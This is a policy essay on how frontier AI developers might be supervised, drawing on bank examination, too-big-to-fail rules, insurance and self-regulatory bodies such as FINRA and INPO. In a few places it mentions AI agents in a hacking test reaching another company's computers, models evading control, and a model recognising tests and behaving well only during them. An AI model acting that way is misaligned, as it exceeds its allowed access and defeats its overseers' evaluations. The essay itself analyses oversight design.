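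Gyges is right about authority, but METR has published at least one finding that Anthropic might have preferred to avoid. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, though it considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Such findings can embarrass a company, but an outsider without legal powers can do nothing about a company that doesn't invite it in.

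Legislators could give supervisors the powers they lack. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), by the legal scholar Peter Wills, proposes that supervisors be able to prohibit, delay or undo the deployment of a model, or order changes to it. Public officials could use these powers while private evaluators did the technical work. Supporters of this arrangement say that the evaluators already know the laboratories, and that using them keeps political appointees out of companies' daily business.

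### What would an examiner measure?

Bank examiners work from accounts that every bank keeps in roughly the same way. They can also learn from many past failures, including those of nearly 500 American banks between 2008 and 2013. As an illustration, the table pairs each part of the CAMELS rating with the nearest thing an examiner might look for at an AI developer.

| Component | At a bank | At an AI developer |
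|---|---|---|
| Capital | Owners' money available to absorb losses | Money or insurance to pay for harm, with no agreed estimate of how much |
| Asset quality | Share of loans that borrowers are failing to repay | Rate of misbehaviour in tests, though training may have taught the model to pass them |
| Management | Competence, honesty and control of risks | Much the same |
| Earnings | Profits over several years | Much the same, but they say little about safety |
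| Liquidity | Cash to meet withdrawals | Ability to stop or withdraw a model quickly |
| Sensitivity | Losses if interest rates or prices move | Changes in behaviour when a model gets new tools or more computing |

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, thinks the measurement problem should come first. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. She considers most companies' safety claims too vague for an auditor to confirm or refute. In her view, outside investigators should spend their time producing new evidence, as scientists do, so that the industry can eventually agree on standards.

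METR's work at Anthropic supports her view. METR's best estimate after eleven weeks inside the company was that progress had doubled in speed, but it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. METR and Anthropic also did not agree on whether the models had crossed the warning threshold, even though they had looked at much of the same private evidence.

Supporters of supervision reply that poor measures are a reason to prefer examiners, who can change their questions from week to week, to fixed rules that depend on a set number. This flexibility helps examiners find problems, but it helps less with forcing companies to fix them. The examiners at Silicon Valley Bank had decades of agreed measures and still felt they needed more proof. An AI supervisor who ordered a developer to stop training because of a disputed test would be in a weaker position.

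An AI supervisor could reasonably start by examining management, because that requires the least new science. It could check whether a test environment really cuts agents off from the internet, whether the company keeps complete logs, whether someone on duty at three in the morning has authority to stop a training run, and whether managers have fixed what they promised to fix last month. These checks would not reveal a model's hidden aims, but they might well have led an examiner to ask how agents in a hacking test could reach another company's computers.

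Such checks would have to be frequent, because a developer can train a model and start using it internally between two annual examinations. A supervisor would probably need automatic alerts from the company's monitoring systems as well as people on site.

### Secrets, loyalties and thieves

The government sees nearly everything inside a bank but shows the public very little of it. This secrecy makes bankers more candid and keeps a poor rating from starting a run, but it also hides examiners' mistakes until a bank fails. Legislators could give AI supervisors the same full access, with a duty to protect trade secrets. Developers could then no longer decide what their regulator sees, but outsiders still couldn't judge the supervisor. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that other scientists can spot evaluators who are lenient or incompetent. A supervisor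 could give the government a complete report at once and publish more of it later, when the technical details have lost their commercial value.

The access would go further than most companies now allow. The Decoder reported that METR wants outside investigators of such incidents to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. For the most thorough inquiries, METR also wants to see what happens when part of that data is missing. This work requires people who could instead work for AI developers, at the salaries those companies pay.

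Examiners can easily become loyal to a company they visit every day. Carmen Segarra, an examiner whom the New York Fed dismissed in 2012, secretly recorded colleagues who seemed reluctant to challenge Goldman Sachs. The New York Fed rejected her allegations. The social distance is even smaller in AI. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

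Wills suggests borrowing safeguards from banking, such as moving supervisors to a different company at least every five years, making them wait several years before working for a company they supervised, and examining the same issue at several companies at once. Rotation would be less effective in AI, where examiners could rotate among only a handful of developers and would meet the same people at each. Agarwal's study suggests another safeguard. If two bodies took turns examining each developer, a persistent gap between their ratings would show which one was more lenient.

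Each new person with access also gives thieves another target. In April 2025 the OCC told Congress that intruders had read its officials' emails, which included sensitive information about banks' finances. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense, and that in May others probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but called both incidents near-misses.

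A stolen model could do more damage than a stolen bank report. The usual answer to this risk is for evaluators to work on the developer's premises and computers, as METR did at OpenAI, and never take a copy of the model away. This protects the model, but what evaluators learn could still be leaked or stolen, and they depend on equipment that the developer controls.

### A growth cap for AI

A supervisor that found serious faults at a developer would need a penalty stronger than a fine the company could ignore but milder than an order to close. As with the Wells Fargo cap, the supervisor could freeze the amount of computing the company uses to train models, or the number of agents it runs internally, until it had made specified repairs. Existing customers would keep their service, and the managers would have a reason to make the repairs quickly because competitors would be pulling ahead.

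Computing is easier to measure than danger, and cloud companies could confirm the figures. But a developer that finds better methods can build a more capable model with the same computing, whereas a bank can't fit more loans into the same total of assets. So the cap would have to fall over time or rule out new models altogether. The supervisor would also have to state in advance what the developer must fix before the cap is lifted, since a seven-year limit would outlast several generations of models.

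## Do the rules for banks that are too big to fail fit AI companies?

Examiners and growth caps deal with one company at a time. The financial crisis of 2008 showed that a bank can also endanger the whole economy through its size and its debts to other firms. When the American investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt that September, lending froze in much of the world, and governments rescued most of the other large banks in trouble. Lenders concluded that the biggest banks were *too big to fail*. A bank whose lenders expect a rescue can borrow cheaply and take larger risks. Legislators responded with extra rules for *systemically important* firms, whose failure would damage the wider economy.

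### What the extra rules require

In the United States, these rules apply automatically to banks with at least $250 billion in assets. For other financial companies, the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a committee of regulators led by the Treasury secretary, decides case by case. The Federal Reserve then supervises any company the council designates.

The most important rule concerns capital. Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and owes 92 to depositors and lenders, so its owners' equity is 8. If borrowers fail to repay 5, the bank's assets fall to 95 and its equity to 3, but its depositors lose nothing. If the bank had started with equity of only 4, the same loss would have left it owing 96 with assets of 95.

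To get back to 8 per cent, the first bank must either raise 5 from investors or sell 57.5 of its assets and use the money to repay debt. If many banks sell at once, prices fall and all of them lose more. The international standards known as Basel III therefore require the most important banks to hold extra capital equal to 1 to 3.5 per cent of their assets, weighted by risk. Regulators can also raise the requirement during a lending boom.

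Stress tests estimate whether a bank's capital would survive a severe recession. In 2025 the Federal Reserve modelled a recession in which unemployment reached 10 per cent and house prices fell by a third. It estimated that 22 large banks would lose a total of about $550 billion and still have more than the minimum required capital.

Large banks must also write closure plans, or *living wills*, which explain how regulators could close them without a rescue. In 2016 regulators judged that the plans of five of the eight most important American banks were not credible. Even an approved plan may go unused. Swiss regulators had an approved plan for Credit Suisse in March 2023, but the Swiss government arranged a takeover by UBS instead, with public guarantees.

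### MetLife's challenge

FSOC designated MetLife, a large American life insurer, in December 2014, and MetLife sued. In March 2016 a federal judge, Rosemary Collyer, cancelled the designation. FSOC had assumed that MetLife was in severe distress and described what would follow, but it had not assessed how likely that distress was, although its own guidance required it to. It had also ignored what designation would cost the company. The government later dropped its appeal, and by the end of 2018 FSOC had released the other three companies it had designated in this way. Mehta (2026) points out in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that FSOC tightened its approach in 2023 and proposed in 2026 to reverse part of the change.

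FSOC could not designate OpenAI or Anthropic under current law, because its power covers only companies with at least 85 per cent of their revenue or assets in finance. Congress would have to pass a new law. A regulator using that law would probably face the same questions about likelihood and cost that MetLife raised, and would have far less data for answering them than exists on life insurers.

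It would also have to specify what kind of failure it was meant to address. "Systemic risk" in AI can mean that lenders and investors lose money when a developer fails, or that many businesses lose a service they depend on. It can also mean that a fault in one model does harm everywhere people use it, even though the developer stays in business.

### If the investment boom ends

In an August 2026 speech, Jeff Schmid, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, asked about AI, "is this industry becoming another too big to fail?" (The Star, *Furious pace of AI investment on some Fed officials' radar now*, 2026). He was concerned partly because AI companies finance one another. *A Fed official is asking whether AI is becoming ‘too big to fail’* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the largest technology companies' AI spending commitments at nearly $2.4 trillion.

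Suppose a data-centre company borrows $10 billion to buy chips because a developer has promised to rent them for five years. If the developer fails after two years, the data-centre company loses its rental income, its chips have lost much of their value, and it can't repay the loan. If the lender is a fund that invests only its clients' money, the clients bear the loss. If the fund borrowed from banks, the banks may lose money too.

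Schmid's colleagues disagreed about how much to worry. The calmer view, according to The Next Web's *The Fed can’t agree on how worried to be about the AI boom*, is that many of the borrowers are highly profitable and can absorb the debt. Mary Daly of the San Francisco Fed called the growth potentially very worrisome but noted that many of the commitments are still only announcements. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, calculated that the data-centre boom was less than half as large, relative to the economy, as the housing boom at its peak, but was growing faster.

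Who bears the losses may matter more than their size. When technology shares collapsed between 2000 and 2002, shareholders lost about $5 trillion, but the banks survived. Losses on American subprime mortgages a few years later were far smaller, but they fell on banks with little capital.

Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* (2026) argues that failing AI companies should go through ordinary bankruptcy because, unlike banks, they don't hold customers' deposits. Customers need their deposits to pay bills, so a court can't easily freeze a large bank's assets for months. Under Chapter 11 of the US bankruptcy code, a company can keep operating while it renegotiates its debts. The institute, which campaigns against monopolies, also doubts that saving jobs would justify a rescue, since Nvidia and Alphabet together employ fewer people than General Motors did in 2008.

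It predicts that the industry will ask for help anyway. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested a federal "backstop" for AI infrastructure, then retracted the idea. Later that month David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote that a reversal in AI investment would risk a recession.

The institute is less convincing when it doubts that generative AI has any economic value, given that Anthropic alone took in $17 billion in a quarter. But its argument for bankruptcy doesn't depend on that doubt. A harder problem, which the institute notes, is that insurers and pension funds have helped to finance data centres. Scherer's article *The AI bubble could burst*, which shares an author with the institute's report, warns that a crash could do more harm than the one in 2008. Regulators could address this danger by applying the existing rules to lenders, for example by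 including an AI crash in the next stress test and making banks report their loans to funds that finance data centres.

Some Democrats want to rule out a rescue in advance. Senator Adam Schiff (2026) said his *Wall Street Journal* article of 19 November called on Congress to make clear that "there will be no taxpayer-funded bailout". Political Wire's *Adam Schiff Plans No-AI-Bailouts Resolution* (2026) reported that he would propose a Senate resolution to that effect. According to *‘Let Them Fail’* (Manríquez, 2026), thirteen House Democrats had already introduced their own in October, days before their party won a majority. The text, by Representative Greg Casar (2026), opposes emergency loans and guarantees for insolvent AI companies, as well as special assistance to rescue financial firms exposed to them.

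The House resolution is nonbinding (Luckey, 2026, *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies*), and even binding promises not to bail out companies are hard to keep. In 2010, Congress restricted the Federal Reserve's power to rescue individual firms, but in March 2023 officials still guaranteed every deposit at Silicon Valley Bank, including those above the insurance limit, because they feared runs on other banks. Closure plans and capital make a refusal to rescue a firm more believable because they reduce the damage from refusing.

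A closure plan would be useful for a frontier developer even if the developer's failure would not endanger banks. When the genetic-testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, its assets for sale included the genetic data of about 15 million customers. A bankrupt developer's assets would include its models' parameters, and its creditors would want the highest price for them. A plan could specify who may buy the parameters, who guards them during the sale, and who pays the staff who watch for misuse.

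### If a widely used service stops

In October 2025 a fault at Amazon Web Services disrupted the websites and apps of companies around the world, including several British banks. Amazon was in no danger of insolvency, so a capital rule would not have prevented the outage.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, gives European financial regulators powers over such suppliers. They decide which technology suppliers are critical by considering how many important financial firms depend on each one, for what tasks, and how easily the firms could replace it. One of three EU financial authorities then oversees each critical supplier. The authority can demand documents, inspect premises and recommend changes, and it can impose daily penalties on a supplier that withholds information. A supplier may reject a recommendation if it explains why, but national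 regulators can, as a last resort, make financial firms stop using the supplier.

The first list, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle and Bloomberg. It did not include OpenAI or Anthropic. If a bank rents Claude through Amazon's cloud, the regulators oversee Amazon's part of the service. They check security and continuity, but not whether the model's answers are sound.

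Britain has a similar regime. The Treasury designates *critical third parties*, and financial regulators set their duties, such as testing their services and reporting serious incidents. The rules took effect in January 2025. A year later the Treasury had not designated any companies, and a House of Commons committee urged it to designate the main AI and cloud providers.

These regimes suit AI developers better than capital rules do, because they apply to any supplier that many firms depend on, whatever might interrupt its service. But they protect only finance, so a hospital or power company that relied on the same model would get no direct protection.

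Customers could cope with an interruption by switching to another model, even when a government causes it, as the US Commerce Department did when it made Anthropic suspend its newest models in June 2026. But if the largest developer stopped serving customers, most of them would turn to its competitors on the same day, and those competitors might not have enough chips to serve them. Regulators could adapt the stress test by asking each developer how many of a failed competitor's customers it could serve within a week.

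### If many systems share a fault

In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers. A fault in a widely used AI model could spread as quickly, and a second supplier would be little help if its model had the same weakness.

Mehta proposes an early-warning system for such weaknesses, based on bank regulation. It covers models that developers use internally. In the first of its two layers, company staff and outside testers report dangerous abilities, security breaches and signs that a model is evading control to a government coordinator. The coordinator passes each report to a group of specialists in a field such as computer security or biological weapons, who have agreed in advance what to do. If the same *jailbreak*, a method of getting round a model's safeguards, worked at two companies within one reporting period, the coordinator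 would know even if neither company knew about the other's problem.

The second layer replaces bank capital with three measures of risk and testing. A model with bad results would face tighter restrictions and more audits. The table shows Mehta's hypothetical example, a research agent that a developer uses internally.

| Measure | How it works | Example | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective Compute-at-Risk | Training computation × autonomy × reach | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Strictest tier starts at 5 × 10²⁵ |
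| Cumulative Red-Team Hours | Hours spent trying to make the model misbehave, weighted by testers' independence and access | 588 | At least 1,000 |
| Alignment Robustness Score | Consistency of safe behaviour under pressure, from 0 to 1 | 0.62 | At least 0.75 |

The example model used 3 × 10²⁶ calculations in training. Mehta gives it 0.70 for autonomy and 0.15 for reach, which would keep it out of the strictest tier. But its developer has disclosed only part of what the model can do, so the coordinator uses the upper ends of the plausible ranges, 0.85 and 0.25. This gives developers a reason to disclose more.

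Testers spent 1,680 hours on the model, but the developer's own staff did 1,200 of those hours, which count as only 360. The model does badly on all three measures, so until independent evaluators have examined it, the developer must stop it from writing to software that other systems use and may not give it more users or tools.

Mehta describes the thresholds as illustrative and reports no experiments. Training computation and hours of testing are measurable, but neither measures danger. The other inputs to the first two measures are largely judgements, and small changes in them matter. For example, if the coordinator lowered the autonomy score from 0.85 to 0.65, the model would leave the strictest tier. The robustness score comes from observed behaviour, but a model that recognised the tests and behaved well during them would score highly.

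A more basic flaw is that Mehta scores each model's autonomy and reach relative to the most autonomous and most widely deployed models in the industry. If every model became twice as autonomous, all the autonomy scores would stay the same. Mehta wants to track the industry's total Compute-at-Risk to detect surges in capability, but this surge would not show up in the total. Two additional signals, benchmark trends and tests for dangerous abilities, might reveal it, but regulators could use those without the formula.

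Banks' measures of risk are imperfect too. Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig found that German banks' own models underestimated how many loans would default. They could check the models against banks' records of defaults, but nobody has comparable records of harm for testing Mehta's measures. Mehta acknowledges that the measures could give false assurance and wants pilot exercises to test and correct them. The reporting system looks more useful for now, since a coordinator can warn one company about a jailbreak found at another without calculating a score.

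### Whose losses capital covers

Even with perfect measures, banks and AI developers would still differ in a basic way. Capital absorbs a bank's own losses, which also protects outsiders, because much of the damage a failing bank does to them comes from its insolvency. But an AI developer can harm outsiders while making a profit. If its model helps someone release a dangerous virus, the developer's reserves will not prevent infections.

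Reserves could compensate some of the victims. Anthropic held $131 billion when it filed to sell shares, enough to pay for many kinds of accident. But the Harvard economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that COVID-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion. Anthropic's money would have covered less than 1 per cent of that, and no company is worth enough to cover it all.

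Bank regulators also have a backup if their rules fail, because a central bank can lend freely in a panic. Mehta points out that governments have no equivalent tool for stopping a dangerous AI system that is already spreading.

### Insurance instead of capital

Mandatory insurance could give an insurer with more money than the developer a reason to prevent a disaster. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm, its developer has $10 billion, and a safety measure that costs $30 million a year would halve the risk.

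| $ million a year | Without insurance | Fully insured |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's expected cost of an accident, or fair premium | 10 | 100 |
| The same with the safety measure | 5 | 50 |
| Saving | 5 | 50 |
| Cost of the safety measure | 30 | 30 |

The uninsured developer rejects the measure because most of the harm would fall on other people, while the insured developer adopts it to get the lower premium. Insurance has this effect only if the law makes developers liable for the harm and the insurer can check that the measure is in place.

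Insurance can also make a company less careful, because someone else pays for its accidents. Economists call this *moral hazard*. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers' inspections, prices and conditions outweigh this effect. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company that did not fund the research, recommends requiring insurance only against catastrophes. One specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its customers, would cover the few largest developers. Developers could not meet the requirement by insuring themselves through subsidiaries.

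The nuclear industry has a similar arrangement. The owner of an American nuclear plant must buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion. This gives each owner a reason to care about safety at the other plants. But the law limits the industry's liability to that total, so victims of a larger disaster would depend on Congress for further compensation.

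An AI insurer would find it much harder to set a premium. In the example, the insurer knew the chance of disaster was 1 in 1,000. If the chance were 1 in 100,000, the fair premium would be $1 million and the safety measure would not be worth buying. If it were 1 in 100, the premium would be $1 billion. Nobody can yet say which of these probabilities is closest for a frontier model. In late 2025, several American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies.

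An insurer that can't calculate an exact premium can still refuse cover until a developer improves its security. But if insurance is compulsory and there is only one insurer, a refusal would shut the developer down. If that insurer were a mutual, it would have the power of a licensing authority and be owned by the companies it licensed.

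## Could an industry-funded body police AI developers, as on Wall Street?

American stockbrokers have helped to police their own industry since 1939. They do so today through the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit company that brokerage firms pay for and help to govern, and that can expel them from the business. FINRA is the best-known American *self-regulatory organisation* (SRO), an industry-funded private body that writes and enforces binding rules under a government agency's supervision. Three plans for an AI body of this kind appeared in June and July 2026.

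### How FINRA polices brokers

In 1938 Congress let brokers form associations to police their own members, because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had too few staff to watch thousands of small firms. Joining was optional at first. Since 1983 almost every firm that trades securities for the public has had to belong to an association, which since a merger in 2007 has been FINRA. It oversees about 3,200 firms and more than 600,000 people who work for them. Most of its budget, more than $1 billion a year, comes from fees based on a firm's revenue, trading and number of brokers.

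FINRA's staff draft each new rule, its board approves the draft, and the SEC publishes it for comment. Most rules take effect only if the SEC then approves them. The SEC can also change or delete FINRA's existing rules.

Examiners visit every firm at least once every four years and the riskier ones more often. If they accuse a broker of cheating customers and the broker denies it, a panel hears the case, usually a FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry. The broker can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. FINRA can bar people from working for any member firm, which can end their careers.

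### A mixed record

FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, both owned the Nasdaq stock market and policed the dealers who traded there. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that for 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares, dealers almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between their buying and selling prices, which was their profit, at a quarter of a dollar or more. After newspapers reported the finding, dealers in several of the largest shares suddenly began to use odd eighths, and the gap roughly halved. The SEC concluded in 1996 that the association had failed to police its members, and made it separate its regulatory arm from the market.

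Allen Stanford fraudulently sold about $7 billion of worthless certificates of deposit, partly through a brokerage that belonged to the National Association of Securities Dealers, FINRA's predecessor. A review that FINRA commissioned in 2009 found that the association's staff had received credible warnings from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005. They did not investigate properly, partly because they doubted they had authority over the certificates.

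Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru (2019) studied the disciplinary records of 1.2 million financial advisers. About 7 per cent had a record of misconduct, and they were five times as likely as the average adviser to offend again. About half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44 per cent of those who did found work elsewhere in the industry within a year. The researchers could study this only because brokers must disclose these records publicly, so the disclosure rule worked better than the discipline.

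Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, gives more recent examples. FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted" but labeled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises lawyers in securities cases, found at least 13 firms that seemed to qualify. Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, has said that some large brokerages find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than obeying the rules.

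A government agency might have done no better. The SEC also had warnings about Stanford from 1997 onwards, and it missed Bernard Madoff's larger fraud despite repeated tips. FINRA does remove a couple of hundred people from the industry in a typical recent year. Its record suggests that an SRO can handle a large volume of routine misconduct by small firms, but is weaker against practices most of its members profit from and against large members, which are almost the only kind an AI body would deal with.

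### Bodies that grew out of accidents

Misconduct by brokers mostly harms their own customers, who complain. Electricity companies and nuclear operators can also harm people who aren't their customers, which is closer to the danger from frontier models.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) began as a voluntary council after a blackout in 1965. It wrote standards for keeping the grid stable, but nobody had to follow them. In August 2003 power lines in Ohio sagged into trees that their owner, FirstEnergy, had failed to trim. FirstEnergy's alarm system had stopped working, so its operators did not see the trouble spreading, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. The official inquiry found several violations of NERC's standards. Congress made such standards compulsory in 2005, under the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), with fines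 of up to $1 million a day.

NERC was slow to set cold-weather standards, even though its standards have legal force. After a freeze caused blackouts in Texas in February 2011, staff at NERC and FERC recommended that power stations prepare for cold weather, and NERC published voluntary guidance. Ten years later, a worse freeze cut power to about 4.5 million homes and businesses in Texas, and more than 200 people died. Compulsory cold-weather standards took effect in 2023. Industry members vote on NERC's drafts, which need a two-thirds majority, so the companies that would pay for a standard can delay it.

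The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has no legal powers. American nuclear operators founded it in December 1979, nine months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Every couple of years, a team that includes engineers from other companies spends about two weeks at each plant and grades it. INPO keeps the grades from the public but shows them to the industry's assembled chief executives, and a bad grade can raise a plant's insurance premium. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees argued that this pressure worked because every operator knew that another accident anywhere could destroy the industry.

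But peer pressure was not enough at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where INPO's criticism had achieved little for years. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut the plant after learning that control-room staff slept on duty. INPO then wrote to the owner's board, and the company's top executives soon left. Across the industry, unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. Federal rules also became stricter in those years, so nobody can say how much of the improvement INPO caused.

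AI developers share some of the nuclear operators' motive, since a disaster at one company would probably bring harsh rules for all. But they lack two conditions that INPO had. In INPO's early years, the operators sold power in separate territories, so an engineer who explained a safety fix to another company wasn't helping a competitor. INPO also had the backing of a government agency that could close a plant.

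### The plans of 2026

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. Companies would become members once they had developed a frontier model. Until the FARO had technical standards, outside auditors would check once a year whether each developer had followed the safety framework it had written. Developers could address the findings before the auditors finalised their report and sent it confidentially to the FARO. Before releasing a substantially new model, a developer would attest that it had followed its framework and tested the model appropriately.

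Under this arrangement, a developer that had promised little could pass easily. Google expects audits of the models themselves to follow. Its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, described the audits as "voluntary" when he launched the paper (Walker 2026, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*).

Hassabis went further in July. Under his plan, developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body would update its tests perhaps every three months and eventually write secret ones, so that developers could not train their models to pass. It could also coordinate a slowdown if the danger became serious enough. The compulsory stage resembles drug approval more than FINRA's work, which is mostly policing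 how firms behave.

Bloomberg reported days later that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC, and that White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles was reviewing it. The plan followed complaints about the government's improvised restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI in June. According to the report, which Claims Journal carried as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), the plan would let Wall Street firms worried about hacking help set standards alongside the AI industry.

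| | Google, June | Hassabis, July | Bessent's plan, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Commerce, Treasury, Energy or another agency | Federal government, agency not named | SEC |
| Before a release | Developer attests that it followed its own framework | Review lasting up to 30 days | Undecided |
| Force | Annual audits of procedure, later of models | Voluntary, then compulsory | Undecided |
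| Money | Industry | Mostly industry | Undecided |

Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body working "before year-end", with independent experts, such as Turing Award winners, holding most of its board seats (Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*). Elon Musk and the heads of Microsoft and OpenAI praised the idea. Kahn reported that David Sacks, who usually opposes technology regulation, thought it better than direct government regulation.

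The government's version then stalled. Officials had circulated a draft executive order to create a self-regulatory organization (SRO) for frontier developers, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's account of later reporting by The Information, attributes the delay to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

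On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026)). OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said they had been in talks for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The companies called the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would have no government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that the same companies had first wanted federal oversight.

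SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting accidents, accredit auditors, and specify how developers should keep promises they have already made. According to 李, its planners had not decided whether it should test models itself or leave that to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office. They expected Meta and most developers of open-weight models to fall outside the first round of assessments.

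By 2 December Congress had passed no law on this, so Google's FARO and the compulsory stage of Hassabis's plan were still proposals. The body closest to existing had the least authority, and experience with such bodies is discouraging. A few years after the 1984 Bhopal disaster, American chemical companies adopted a safety code called Responsible Care, which had no outside inspection or penalties. Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) found that participants reduced their pollution no faster than other chemical companies, and possibly more slowly.

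### Thomas's design

Mark Thomas, whose April article helped start the discussion, filled in many of the missing details at the end of July in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026). Membership would be compulsory for any company with a model that took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train, a threshold that only a handful of models on the market cross. SAFA would set its own threshold, but in Thomas's scheme the government supervisor would update the number and later replace it with a test of capability, because the SRO's existing members would be tempted to set the threshold where it suited them.

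FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. Thomas proposes a board on which independent governors would also outnumber industry ones, by two or three. The member companies would elect the industry governors together, so that no company owned a seat. A new independent governor would need majority support from both the industry governors and the existing independent ones. The supervisor could veto a candidate, but only the board could remove a sitting governor.

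The supervisor would be a new agency within the Commerce Department, built from the part of CAISI that tests models. Every SRO rule would need its approval. It could also ask the SRO for a rule on a given subject by a deadline, and write the rule itself if the SRO's response was inadequate. The power to write rules would address the weakness seen in NERC's handling of cold weather, since FERC can order NERC to propose a standard but cannot write one itself.

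Examiners would audit data selection, training and monitoring after release. Models would have to pass safety tests before use, even if a developer used them only internally. The SRO would impose lighter penalties, such as extra testing, while the supervisor could impose large fines or suspend a model. A developer could appeal to the SRO's board, then to the supervisor, then to a federal court. Each company would also have safety officers, who might need a licence from the SRO to sign off on tests. Losing that licence would be a personal penalty, much like a FINRA ban for a broker.

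Thomas expects good engineers to cost about $1 million a year each. A staff of 300 would therefore cost $300 million a year, less than half a per cent of Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue. A charge on companies that supply computing would fund the SRO, and those companies would pass it on to their customers. The law would set a minimum and maximum so that nobody could underfund the SRO.

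Open-weight models need different treatment because their developers may be abroad and have no reason to cooperate. Thomas would make the companies that run these models responsible. They could use only models that the supervisor had cleared and listed on a register, and they would have to attest that they had not weakened the safeguards. The rules would not cover a person who downloads a model to a private computer, as Thomas largely concedes, but businesses account for most use.

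CAISI is an unstable agency on which to build the supervisor. Kahn reported that its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and that the administration had replaced its first choice for the job, Colin Burns, because he had once worked for Anthropic. Thomas admits that the Commerce Department leans towards industry, but sees drawbacks in every alternative. The SEC knows how to supervise SROs, but has neither the technical staff nor the security clearances to judge whether a model could help make a biological weapon.

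### Five members instead of 3,200

If FINRA expels a brokerage, FINRA's income barely changes, and the brokerage's customers move their accounts to one of thousands of others. An AI body with five members paying equal shares would lose a fifth of its budget if one left, and a suspended developer's customers might overwhelm the other developers. Thomas's charge on computing reduces the body's financial dependence on its members but does not remove it, because Google both sells computing and builds models, and it owns part of Anthropic.

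In a body of five developers, everyone would also know which company a rule on open weights or internal agents was aimed at. A FINRA rule about commissions, by contrast, binds thousands of firms, and few can predict exactly who will gain. Thomas sees an advantage in a small membership, since some developer will always want a given rule enforced against its rivals. But developers could also trade favours, with one overlooking another's weak security in return for silence about its own testing. Nasdaq dealers kept the gap between their buying and selling prices wide for years, even though there were more of them.

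On a board with seven independent governors and five from the industry, Thomas's procedure for choosing independent governors would let three industry governors block any candidate they found too critical. Developers would respect the governors chosen this way, but the procedure might exclude some of the best overseers because developers don't respect them.

Independent people are also harder to find in a small field. FINRA bars its public governors from having a material business relationship with a member. The people under discussion as SAFA's scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, who heads METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and advises CAISI. The planners had not yet approached everyone on their list. Christiano probably would not pass FINRA's test for governors, though an adviser does not have to.

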